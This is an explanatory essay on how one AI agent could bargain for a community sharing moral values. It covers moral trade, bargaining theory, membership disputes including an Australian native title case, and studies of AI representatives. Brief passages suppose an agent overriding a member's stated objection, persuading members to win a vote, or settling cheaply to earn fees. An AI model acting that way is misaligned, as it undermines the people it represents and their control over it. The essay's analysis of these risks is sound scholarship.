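# Representing a whole value community through a single AI bargaining agent

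## What would it mean for one AI agent to bargain for a community of shared values?

A value community is a set of people who share a concern for some state of the world and might bargain over it together. Examples include religions, conservation movements and moral schools such as utilitarianism. These groups already negotiate through human representatives, who buy land, settle lawsuits and trade political support. AI systems now negotiate too, so far mostly over prices and contract terms, and a community might in time have a single AI system, a *community agent*, negotiate for all its members. The agent would work from a mandate, a set of instructions on what it may seek, concede and refuse. Its counterparty could be a person, another community or another agent.

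Writing the mandate is hard because people who share a concern rarely give it the same weight. Two conservationists can both want to protect forests and spare animals pain, yet disagree about how much forest to give up to prevent a given amount of pain. Someone negotiating for herself can settle this privately, but a community's agent needs an answer that can represent every member, including those who would have answered differently.

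### Moral trade

In ordinary trade, people with different needs or tastes exchange goods and both benefit. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that people with different moral views can do something similar. He defined moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In the central case, the exchange makes the world better according to each party's moral view.

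His main example concerns two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering that the meat industry causes. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He eats meat because it is a bit more convenient and he does not think that animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty. Either can end the deal at any time, and once a year they ask each other how they are keeping up. Paul still does not think that animals matter morally, but he gives up meat because doing so sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to such causes. She would not give 1 percent of her income for poverty relief alone, but she agrees to because the deal also roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

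The parties can even hold opposite views on the issue. In a second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, an aid charity they both like.

People have occasionally tried moral trade in practice. During the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let voters in different states swap votes, and thousands of people posted offers. In 2012 a site called Repledge set out to match donations to the two main parties against each other and send the money to charity. It closed before any swap took place, which Ord attributed to unresolved legal questions about political donations. He thought trust was the bigger obstacle to moral trade in general. Victoria has to believe that Paul is really not eating meat, and that he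 would not have given it up anyway. No contract can establish the second point. A market in moral trade could also reward bad behaviour, since a person who thinks animals do not matter might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop.

A moral trade improves the world only by the standards of the people who make it, and Ord accepted that it could make things worse by the standards of people outside the deal. When a whole community is the trading party, a member who dislikes the terms is in much the same position as those outsiders, even though the deal is made in her name.

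### Why rival communities might bargain over large resources

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik imagined two movements competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to drastically reduce suffering in the wild, even if most wildlife habitat disappears. If each side has an even chance of winning outright, and total victory scores 100 and total defeat 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists may care more about the diversity of species, or about large animals, than about the number of insects. The welfarists could offer to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, choosing the ones the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of everything. If the ecologists rate that outcome at 60, both sides get 60 for certain instead of a gamble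 worth 50.

The gain arises because each movement cares more about some parts of what it defends than others. Tomasik expected the two sides to divide the gain according to their power, roughly each side's chance of winning a fight, regardless of people's intuitions about fairness.

The stakes could become very large if people come to control resources far beyond Earth. *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, describes a case where most people hold common-sense moral views and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority might be content with a flourishing Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority, so each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups may also differ in which natural places they value, how soon they want benefits and how much risk they will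 accept, which would give them more to trade. Very capable AI could help by drafting contracts that neither side can break and by supplying enormous numbers of delegates with time to look for deals.

These arguments are speculative, and the same essay gives reasons for doubt. Two groups may have little to offer each other if each wants as much as possible of one very particular thing, with no diminishing returns. This can be true even of groups that look alike. Two religions that both prize worship, but of different gods, may gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with environmentalists. Threats are the more serious worry. A party that does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from one that does. Forethought warned that if groups carried out even a small share of such threats, the damage could cancel much of the good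 from trade.

### Principals, agents and the bargain itself

Lawyers and economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, drew five duties of an agent from the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law: loyalty to the principal's benefit, obedience to the limits of the authority granted, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Each duty is fairly clear when the principal is one person selling a bicycle, but loyalty is much less clear when the principal is a hundred people and a deal benefits some of them, by their own standards, and harms others.

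Bargaining theory describes what the agent is trying to achieve. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if no deal is made. Kıbrıs (2008) stressed in his survey, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any single party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. No party should therefore accept less than it would have had without a deal. Similarly, in Ord's account of moral trade, the status quo is the default, and a deal must beat it on both moral views.

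Usually many possible deals beat the default, and the parties have to pick one. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two parties' payoffs from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ for their payoffs at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two gains:

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)

A lopsided deal scores poorly under this rule, because a gain close to zero for either side pulls the product towards zero. Nash showed that no other rule satisfies four conditions together. The rule must choose a deal that can't be improved for one party without hurting the other. It must treat parties in identical positions identically. Its choice must not depend on the scale used to measure either party's payoffs, and it must not change when options the parties would not have chosen are removed.

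Kıbrıs illustrated the rule with a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union during the accession process. If talks fail, both get 0. Suppose the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the country's is t. The product (1 − t) × t is largest at t = 1/2, so they settle on that tariff. Suppose instead that the country's payoff is √t, so it gains less from each further rise in the tariff and is more averse to risk. The product (1 − t) × √t is largest at t = 1/3, so the country gets a lower tariff. The available tariffs and the outcome if talks fail are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the country's preferences are described.

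That description is the hard part for a community agent. The formula takes one payoff function per party, so somebody has to decide what the community's function is before the agent can calculate anything.

### Why many moral goals are public goods

A club that negotiates a discount on running shoes does not need its members to agree about shoes, because each member can decide whether to buy a pair. Moral goals can seldom be divided among individuals in this way. A forest either survives or is lost for everyone who cares about it, whether or not they helped to save it.

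Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses "moral public good", a term it credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as poverty relief in distant countries or an end to factory farming. The essay treats such goods as entirely non-excludable, meaning that once the good exists, nobody can keep its benefits from anyone who wanted it.

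The essay illustrates these goods with a thought experiment in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can use it for something only she values, or for something everyone values a thousandth as much. Acting alone, everyone chooses the private good. If they all switched to the shared good, each would get a million times as much of it as she could produce alone, and would end up a thousand times better off by her own lights. But each would do better still if the others switched and she did not. Governments have mostly handled this free-rider problem through taxes, and Forethought found it surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even assuming very advanced AI.

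People who share a moral concern have a reason to bargain as a group, since a collective deal can commit everyone to contribute. They also share the losses, because when the community gives up part of what it protects, members who opposed the deal cannot keep their portion of the world as it was.

### What AI agents can and cannot yet do

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) lists automated negotiation among the tools that AI could soon make possible. A companion piece, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, describes how it might work. Each party has an AI delegate that reads background documents, asks its principal about the points it is least sure of, and builds a model of what the principal wants. The delegate then negotiates through a neutral mediating system, which can receive confidential information from both sides without passing it on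 and which searches for deals that both would think well of. The delegate consults its principal on important questions it cannot confidently judge. It then presents a proposal and explains what the principal would have to give up to get more.

Forethought acknowledges several weak points. Theorems in economics imply that a party will sometimes do better by misleading the mediator. Designers can reduce this incentive, but removing it would mean giving up many good deals. High-stakes use would need better security than exists today. Nobody yet knows how to make a delegate reliably serve a principal's real interests rather than please them in the moment. About communities, Forethought says only that some delegates might represent groups or coalitions, and it does not explain how such a delegate would learn what a divided group wants.

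AI agents already act for individual people and firms. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees. An AI model interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then haggled with no further human input. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people exchanged the actual goods. In parallel runs that mixed a stronger and a weaker model, the stronger one sold the same items for $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. They were volunteers from an AI company, so their enthusiasm may not carry over to other people. But they did not notice weaker representation, which is a concern for any scheme that relies on members to complain.

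PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes companies that already use AI agents to negotiate supplier contracts while still working out how much authority to give them. Liu ran 17 openly available models through simulated consumer negotiations. Depending on the model, they reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 6 to 75 percent of cases. Those models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest current systems may well do better. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf did not yet exist. In October, Loupia (2026) reported in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic was asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

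In all of this work, the agent has one principal, or one objective set in advance. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms and suppliers, fixes the payoff objective and then measures how well the agent pursues it. This is a sensible way to test bargaining skill, but a value community would first have to decide on its objective.

### A community of one hundred

A small example shows why that is difficult. A community of 100 people holds claims on 100 units of protected nature. All of them care about both wild nature and suffering, but they differ in their exchange rate between the two. Sixty members would give up a unit of nature if that prevented at least 2 units of suffering elsewhere, while the other forty would require at least 8. A counterparty that wants to use the land offers to prevent 4 units of suffering for each unit of nature. If there is no deal,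 all 100 units stay protected and the counterparty prevents no extra suffering.

| Members | Least they would accept for one unit of nature | What the offer of 4 is worth to them, in units of nature | Result for each unit traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty | 2 | 2 | gain of 1 |
| Forty | 8 | 0.5 | loss of 0.5 |

Dividing the claims, so that the sixty trade their 60 units and the forty keep their 40, would work for ordinary property but not here, because the forty care about all 100 units, whoever holds the claim. Trading 60 units would prevent 240 units of suffering. Assuming that everyone's rate stays the same however much they trade, the sixty value that at 120 units of nature, a net gain of 60. The forty value it at only 30 units, so each of them considers the world worse by 30 units of nature, even though their own share is untouched. Giving each member a personal agent, an AI system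 that negotiates for that person only, would not by itself change this. A veto would protect the forty, but the sixty would then have to forgo a trade that they think would make the world much better.

The community also has no single rate of its own that the agent could look up. A majority of members would vote to accept the offer of 4, but an agent that used the average of the hundred members' rates, which is 4.4, would refuse it.

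## Who belongs to the community, and what if people belong to several?

In the community of one hundred, sixty members would accept the counterparty's offer and forty would refuse it. The majority would refuse if 21 people who share the forty's view joined before the vote, or if 21 of the sixty turned out not to be members. A community agent therefore has to identify the community's members before it can work out what they want.

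### The boundary problem

A group can vote on who may join it only after someone has decided who may vote. Holding a vote to decide that raises the same problem, and so on without end. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in a 1983 article. He concluded that democratic theory cannot settle disputes over boundaries, because a group must already be defined before it can make decisions democratically.

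Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* gives the example of Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in both Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. An old-style unionist might have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have thought either boundary arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats and still disagree about whose votes to count.

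The economist Joseph Schumpeter was willing to let every people define itself. Song (2012) recounts in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that the political scientist Robert Dahl thought this led to absurdities. By that standard, Britain at the end of the eighteenth century would count as a democracy, although only one adult in twenty could vote. Dahl doubted that democratic ideas alone could definitively settle who belongs to a people, but he formulated two principles that later writers have debated.

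The first, the all-affected principle, gives a say to everyone a decision affects. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that this can be circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. He avoided the circle by including everyone any possible decision might affect, which means practically everyone in the world.

Arrhenius thinks this drastic step is unnecessary. In his view, a person has a stake if the available options differ in value for her. Suppose group X can choose a policy that gives X 10 units and leaves group Y 10 units worse off, or one that gives X 5 and leaves Y as it was. Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy X picks, so we can see that Y should have some influence without knowing the outcome. Arrhenius answers Whelan similarly, saying that we find out who has a stake through evidence and argument and don't need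 a vote, just as utilitarians don't need one to establish what wellbeing is.

Even so, having a stake may not give someone a right to take part. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, points out that job candidates have a lot at stake in an appointment, yet nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand only that the committee consider them fairly. Arrhenius responds to similar examples by saying that influence can take many forms, from a veto to a chance to make one's case. Miller thinks this stretches the word "influence" too far. Both positions allow a community to hear some outsiders without giving them a vote.

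Dahl's second principle, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone who must obey a group's binding decisions. Miller thinks it is usually the better of the two, because a vote gives people some protection against domination by those who rule them. But the principle assumes that the group already has authority over certain people and issues. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that the principle has serious difficulties even in its best form, and that theorists should treat it as part of the all-affected principle.

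Miller proposes asking which groups would work well as democracies. He favours groups with a stable membership that make many decisions over time, so that people who lose on one issue can win on another, and with enough solidarity that members look for terms everyone can accept. Song defends the territorial state on similar grounds. Abizadeh (2012), in *On the Demos and its Kin*, objects to the idea of a people whose boundaries exist before politics begins, and concludes that the people entitled to rule are in principle unbounded. Song replies that a people without limits would be too large and unstable to sustain political equality and solidarity.

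### From territory to values

Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* lists a third principle, which gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural affinities. She reports that academics favour it less than the other two. But it is the closest to the idea of a value community, and the other two work badly for such groups.

Under the all-affected principle, if caring about a forest is enough to give someone a stake in it, a deal over the forest affects everyone with strong views about it, including the people on the other side of the negotiation. In Tomasik's example, the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists would each get a say in the other's mandate. If caring is not enough, only people who live near the forest or earn money from it qualify, and most of the conservation movement is excluded. Arrhenius himself sees a problem with counting concern alone, since a person disgusted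 by what her neighbour reads should have no power over the neighbour's reading.

The all-subjected principle, which would include everyone a deal binds, is circular here because a deal binds only people who are already members. If the people is unbounded, as Abizadeh argues, there is no other community to bargain with. Miller's approach is more useful because it can help to judge whether a set of people could act together for years, but it does not establish whether a particular person belongs.

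### Four tests of membership

A community could count as members people who say they belong, people on a formal roll, people who accept a doctrine, or people whose conduct shows that they share its concerns. Three examples show how these tests differ. A lapsed believer is still on her church's roll but stopped believing years ago, no longer attends and no longer calls herself a member. A silent sympathiser gives money to protect forests but has never joined anything. A newcomer joins a conservation movement a week before it votes on a mining deal, because he wants the deal to pass.

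| Test | Lapsed believer | Silent sympathiser | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Out | Out until she speaks up | In at once |
| Formal enrolment | In until someone removes her | Out | In, unless the roll has closed |
| Acceptance of a doctrine | Out, if she answers honestly | In, if anyone asks her | In, if he is willing to lie |
| Revealed concern | Out, once her past conduct stops counting | In | Out, unless he has prepared for months |

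Joining a group to change its decisions is called entryism. Self-declaration offers almost no protection against it. Formal enrolment protects better if the roll closes before negotiations begin, but this also excludes sincere latecomers.

Someone has to write the doctrine for a doctrinal test, which brings back the boundary problem. The wording may also determine the outcome of the bargain. If the community of one hundred admitted only people who thought a unit of nature was worth at least 8 units of suffering, only the forty would belong, and the agent would refuse the offer of 4.

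Revealed concern is harder to fake because it depends on what people have done with their money and time. An AI agent might be able to estimate it from records of donations, purchases and volunteering. But this would require intrusive data collection and favour people with money to give. It could also make silent sympathisers parties to deals made by a body they never asked to join.

None of the tests handles all three people well. A reasonable combination would close the membership roll before talks open, ask members every few years to confirm that they still belong, and let sympathisers give their views without voting. It would still leave out people who are not yet born or not yet members.

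### Who could bargain for the Wangan and Jagalingou people?

Australian courts have had to deal with these questions in native title cases. Native title is the legal recognition of rights in land that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples hold under their traditional laws and customs. Before anyone can claim native title or negotiate over it for a group, someone has to establish who is in the group.

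Under Australia's Native Title Act 1993, "all the persons" who hold the rights must authorise the people who claim on their behalf. They must use their traditional process for making such decisions if they have one, and otherwise agree on a process. The Federal Court of Australia explained in *Malone v State of Queensland* (2023) that the group determines its own composition, but not arbitrarily, because it must apply its traditional laws. The membership rule is supposed to predate any vote. This is meant to prevent the regress that troubled Whelan, in which a group can't vote on who belongs without first deciding who may vote.

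The case concerned a claim to about 30,000 square kilometres of central Queensland, filed in 2004 for the Wangan and Jagalingou people. Members had to be descended, by birth or adoption, from one of several named ancestors and identify as Wangan or Jagalingou. The trial judge accepted that people at the group's first meeting had drawn those two names out of a hat.

In April 2016, with the claim still undecided, the group met to vote on an agreement with the mining company Adani, which wanted to dig the Carmichael coal mine on part of the land. The agreement allowed for the surrender of native title over up to 2,750 hectares. The Federal Court of Australia described the meeting in *Kemppi v Adani Mining Pty Ltd (No 4)* (2018). Staff of the regional native title service registered 341 people. They gave green wristbands to members and a red one to a woman who was not a member but might hold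 title to the land, and who could also vote. Those present first confirmed that tradition required no particular procedure for such a decision and agreed to vote by a show of hands. They then approved the agreement by 294 votes to 1, with three abstentions. Seven of the group's twelve official representatives signed it, and the other five went to court.

The opponents' witnesses said that nobody had checked identities at the door, that the meeting was about twice as large as any before it, and that buses had brought many people they had never seen at a group meeting. The native title service said that its staff, including anthropologists, had admitted only eligible adults. Entryism could produce a large crowd of strangers, but so could good publicity, and there had been notices in seven newspapers, letters to known members and help with travel. The judge thought most of the opponents' evidence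 was irrelevant because the case was mainly about whether the service had acted lawfully in certifying the agreement. He dismissed the case, and an appeal also failed, as Mining Weekly reported in *Adani wins native title battle*.

The group's membership rule kept changing. At a meeting in 2019, the group removed six ancestors from the list, and three women who descended from them lost their membership. All three had been among the twelve representatives in 2016. One member testified that she had voted for the removal because advisers told her those ancestors did not belong. The three women then filed their own claim. In February 2020 the remaining claimants added a requirement that others must accept a member as being from the area. The appeal judges thought this was an attempt to defeat the women's claim. In October the group restored the six ancestors, and the women dropped their claim.

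The trial judge ruled in 2021 that native title did not exist in the area, and the appeal judges upheld the ruling in 2023. The trial judge treated the repeated changes as evidence that the group had no settled law of membership, and he found too little evidence that its laws and customs had continued since before colonisation. The claimants attributed many of the changes to legal advice and the state's demands for documents. The courts replied that a group cannot leave the content of its own laws to lawyers or anthropologists.

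Few value communities would have to prove a connection with law from before colonisation, so they need not expect the same result in court. But events could easily happen in the same order. The Wangan and Jagalingou people voted on a major deal in 2016 and were still changing the definition of the group in 2020, when a change could look like a tactic. Communities therefore have good reason to settle their membership rule before any offer arrives. A later change in membership may also require a new mandate. In another native title case, the Federal Court of Australia ordered a "reconstituted claim group" to meet again, by February 2025, to authorise its representatives.

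### Counting people who belong to two communities

When two native title claims cover the same land, the court hears them together. Value communities can also overlap, since the same person may be both a Catholic and a conservationist.

Suppose communities A and B have 60 members each and 20 people belong to both, so together they contain 100 people. They negotiate jointly with community C, which has 110 members and shares none with either. If each community's weight equals its headcount, the 20 shared members count twice, and A and B outweigh C by 120 to 110 even though C has more people. Counting by membership also invites abuse, because A could double its weight by registering the same 60 people under a second name.

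One remedy is to split each person's weight equally among her communities. Another is to let people allocate it themselves. In the table, 15 of the 20 shared members give all their weight to A and 5 give it all to B. A third remedy is to discount the combined weight of communities with correlated support, which tend to back the same things, often because they share members. Here a discount of one sixth reduces the total to 100.

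| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Total | Weight of a person in one community | Weight of a person in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 60 | 60 | 120 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Own allocation | 55 | 45 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Discount of one sixth | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

All three remedies restore C's lead, but each has drawbacks. An equal split assumes that people care equally about all their communities, and it gives each community a reason to press its members to leave the others. Letting people allocate their own weight avoids that assumption but encourages tactical choices, since a member who expects A to succeed without her can move her weight to B. Both methods need a register that links people's memberships, which could reveal someone's religion to her political allies. A discount can be based on an estimate of the overlap, without names.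 But it also reduces the weight of the 80 people who belong to only one community, and each of them still counts for half as much as someone who belongs to both.

Some people may deserve more weight than others. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if rights to take part rest on interests, it is not obvious that everyone's rights should be equal. Someone who cares about both forests and churches might have more at stake in a deal that affects both. But membership is a poor measure of that stake, because joining a second community can take almost no effort.

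How much weight to give someone who belongs to two communities also depends on whether the communities are bargaining over the same thing. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle* that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how far that decision affects her, whatever her weight in other decisions. On that view, when the two communities negotiate over unrelated matters, she should have her full weight in each rather than split it between them. The joint negotiation with C is a single decision, so belonging to both communities doesn't entitle her to be counted twice.

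Shared members can have even more influence when A and B bargain with each other. Suppose a deal needs a majority in each community, which is 31 votes out of 60. If all 20 shared members support it, the deal needs only 11 more votes in each community, so it can pass with the support of 42 people out of 100. If each shared member's vote is instead split equally between A and B, each community has a total weight of 50, and the shared members contribute 10 to each. The deal would then need 16 more supporters in each community, or 52 people in all.

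### What game theory says about overlapping groups

Cooperative game theory studies how people divide what they can achieve together. Most of its models of bargaining between groups put each person in exactly one group. *Bargaining and membership*, by Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, starts from such a model and lets members choose whether to stay in their group or leave and bargain alone.

A rule called the Owen value divides the gains. Suppose people arrive one at a time, and each receives whatever her arrival adds to what those already present can achieve. A person's Owen value is the average of what she receives over all the orders of arrival that keep each group's members together. If a deal worth 1 needs the consent of three people and each bargains alone, each gets 1/3. If two of them form a group, they get 1/4 each and the outsider gets 1/2, so either member would gain by leaving the group.

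Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga proved that, even with such incentives, the group eventually reaches a point where nobody can gain by switching, provided members move one at a time and only when they gain from it. They showed that the movers' gains add up to zero over any series of moves that returns the group to its starting point. If every move produced a gain, the total would be above zero, so members cannot keep moving in a loop.

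The 20 people who belong to both A and B do not fit this model, in which a person can only stay in her one group or stand alone. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga cite 2006 work by Albizuri and colleagues that extends the Owen value to coalition configurations, in which groups may share members. This extension provides a way to divide the gains among overlapping communities. But the proof that people eventually stop moving covers only separate groups, so it does not rule out endless switching when people can hold several memberships and drop them one at a time.

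## What is faithful representation, and how close do AI systems come to it?

A community's bargaining agent has to speak for members who are absent from the talks. One member may want it to repeat her instructions word for word, while another may want it to do what she would have done if she had heard the offer herself. Political theorists were debating this difference long before AI agents could represent people.

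### Instructions and judgement

A delegate follows the instructions of the people she represents, while a trustee follows her own view of what is best for them. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin called the dispute over which of these a representative should be the "mandate-independence controversy."

The most famous defence of the trustee comes from Edmund Burke, who represented Bristol in the eighteenth-century British Parliament. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* quotes his view that Parliament was the assembly of one nation with one interest, not "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests". Once elected, Bristol's representative was therefore a member of Parliament rather than a member of Bristol. A negotiation between deep ecologists and animal welfarists is much closer to Burke's congress of ambassadors. His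 case for independence assumes a common interest that rival communities lack, so it does little to justify a community agent overruling its members.

Pure delegation has its own problem, because no mandate can cover every offer. Suppose the community of one hundred tells its agent to trade at 4 units of suffering or better for each unit of nature. The counterparty then offers 6, starting in thirty years. The mandate does not cover delay, so a strict delegate would have to stop and ask the community.

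Pitkin thought theorists should not try to dissolve this tension. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wanted to protect the autonomy of both the representative and the people represented. In her account, representatives act in people's interests and stay responsive to them. They may depart from people's wishes but must then give a good explanation. A community could apply this by letting its agent use judgement on matters the mandate doesn't cover and requiring it to give reasons whenever it goes against what members have said.

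Jane Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) added types of representation that were missing from the older debate. In promissory representation, politicians keep the promises they made before an election. In anticipatory representation, they do what they expect voters to reward at the next election. Gyroscopic representatives follow their own convictions, which are why voters chose them. Surrogate representatives speak for people outside their own district.

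An AI agent could fit any of these descriptions. A written mandate would make it promissory. If members vote on the finished deal, the agent has to be anticipatory, and it might then win the vote by changing members' minds instead of serving their wishes. An agent that the community chose for its character would be gyroscopic. An agent that took account of silent sympathisers outside the membership would be their surrogate.

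These accounts mostly assume that the group already has interests to represent. Saward, in *The Representative Claim*, starts instead from the claim to represent someone. Somebody puts forward a representative and a picture of the people represented, and an audience may accept or reject both. This covers unelected representatives. A developer who offers an agent as the voice of conservationists is also claiming something about conservationists, perhaps that they put species before individual animals. Conservationists who do not recognise themselves in that picture can contest it.

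The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andrew Rehfeld's theory that someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts her as one. In a negotiation, that audience could be the counterparty, which has an incentive to accept whichever agent offers it the best terms. Community members therefore need their own way to reject an agent's claim to speak for them.

### Stated, considered and idealised values

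Even an agent that follows its members closely needs to know which of their values to follow. Stated values are those a person reports when asked. Considered values are those she holds after learning more, hearing objections and taking some time to think. Idealised values are those she would hold if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in *Moral Realism* (1986) that a person's good is what a fully informed version of herself would want her to want. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

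Forty members say they would need 8 units of suffering prevented for each unit of nature. After a week of reading about how wild animals die, one of them might settle on 3. An agent following her stated value would refuse the offer of 4, while one following her considered value would accept it. An agent that served her idealised values might predict the change and accept the offer over her objection, without waiting for her to do the reading.

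Stated values are easy to collect, but they depend on how the question is framed. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys) gives the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards the ban if an interviewer asks about children's mental health, and against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

Considered values are better grounded, but it can be hard to tell reflection from persuasion. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build AI agents that would express their preferences about home energy. One participant, who opposed automatic control of appliances, realised on reading the agent's answer that the real objection was to control by outside companies, which looks like a considered value. Another wanted a discount tariff for poorer households to vary by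 time of day, partly to discourage people from sitting in front of the television. The agent's answer mentioned that such households may struggle to change when they use power, and the participant then said the answer had captured everything they would want. Fell suspects that people sometimes accepted the answer that made them look more considerate.

Idealised values are also impossible to check. Two designers could disagree about what a member would believe if she were fully informed, and asking her would not settle it, since the idealisation is meant to correct her actual opinion. This problem is especially serious for a religion, because a designer who regards faith as a factual error would produce an agent that represents believers by arguing for what they would want as atheists.

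The safest target is a considered value that the member has confirmed herself. An agent can still use a guess about her idealised values to decide what to ask her. Asking members is slower than predicting their values, and it depends on their being willing to answer.

### Reaching the outcome that the person would have reached

A community also needs some way to test an agent. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), an economics paper about taxing people whose AI agents make choices for them, distinguishes two kinds of failure. An agent may misread the person, or it may read her correctly but also pursue another objective, such as a higher volume of transactions. If a firm earned a fee on every deal, its agent could know each member's exchange rate perfectly and still settle for too little.

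Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, proposed a standard that covers both failures because it is based on results. They consider it too strict to require an agent to say exactly what the person would have said, since much of what people say, such as their choice of style, doesn't affect the decision. That requirement can also be too lax, because small errors may grow as a discussion goes on.

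They ask instead whether the agent leads to an equivalent outcome. Let π* describe how the people themselves would behave, and π̃ how the group behaves when agents replace some or all of them. Let τ be the decision procedure, such as a vote or a round of talks. The procedure ends in an outcome ω, and Q(ω) lists what that outcome is worth to each person. The measure is

max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] under π* and τ, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ and τ )

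where E is the expected value and L is the gap between the two lists. A gap of zero means that, on average, the agents' outcomes are worth as much to each person as those the people would have reached themselves. Taking the maximum means that the agents must pass under the procedure that shows them at their worst.

That last condition matters. Suppose the hundred members vote on the offer of 4 through personal agents, and one agent wrongly reports that one of the forty would accept. The vote changes from 60–40 to 61–39, but the offer passes either way, so a majority vote does not reveal the mistake. A procedure that gave larger minorities more protection might reveal it.

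The standard also treats the person's own participation as the ideal. If a skilled negotiator would have talked her into a bad deal, a perfect representative would make the same deal.

Jarrett and colleagues tried the idea on data from 2,290 people in the UK, who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a joint statement, each person critiqued it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the critique in a participant's place, using her opinion on the question and what she had written about other questions. One participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model agreed with the draft and added that reservation, while the smaller one only agreed.

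The revised statements scored about as well when trained models wrote the critiques as when people wrote their own. Untrained models did clearly worse. A person's other writing predicted her critique much better than demographic facts did.

This was an easier task than full representation, because people had already written their own opinions. Another AI model, not the participants, estimated how much each participant would agree with the result. By that estimate, replacing even one person's critique with an untrained model's clearly lowered agreement. But a second AI judge, which compared the revised statements, found little difference between trained and untrained models, probably because the mediator tended to ignore outlying critiques. Such a test can make it look easy to represent someone the procedure would have ignored anyway. Jarrett and colleagues intended their agents for simulating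 decisions and did not recommend them as substitutes for people.

### Habermolt

Low and Duys went further and put such agents to public use. Their website, Habermolt, lets people send AI agents to group discussions in their place. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

A user first chats with her agent, which asks about her values and saves what it learns in a text file that serves as its memory. On a schedule she sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences on her behalf, though she may not know that the discussion exists. She can also send the agent to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews her about the topic.

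Agents can read one another's opinions and propose statements for the whole group. Each agent ranks all the proposals, and the Schulze method picks a winner. For each pair of statements, the method counts how many agents prefer one to the other. If A beats B and B beats C, A has an indirect win over C, which is only as strong as the weaker of those two wins. The winning statement is one whose strongest win over every rival, direct or indirect, is at least as strong as that rival's strongest win over it. When an agent adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents next visit. The group therefore always has a current winner, even if its members are never online together.

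**Opinions written without a fresh interview were more alike.** Low and colleagues compared opinions within each discussion using cosine similarity, a score that approaches 1 as texts become closer in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were slightly more alike than those of agents with shorter memories.

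Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 from memory, and people who complete an interview may already have more unusual views. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users really agree. But 36 people are unlikely to have chosen the same opening words, so the model evidently supplied some of the content.

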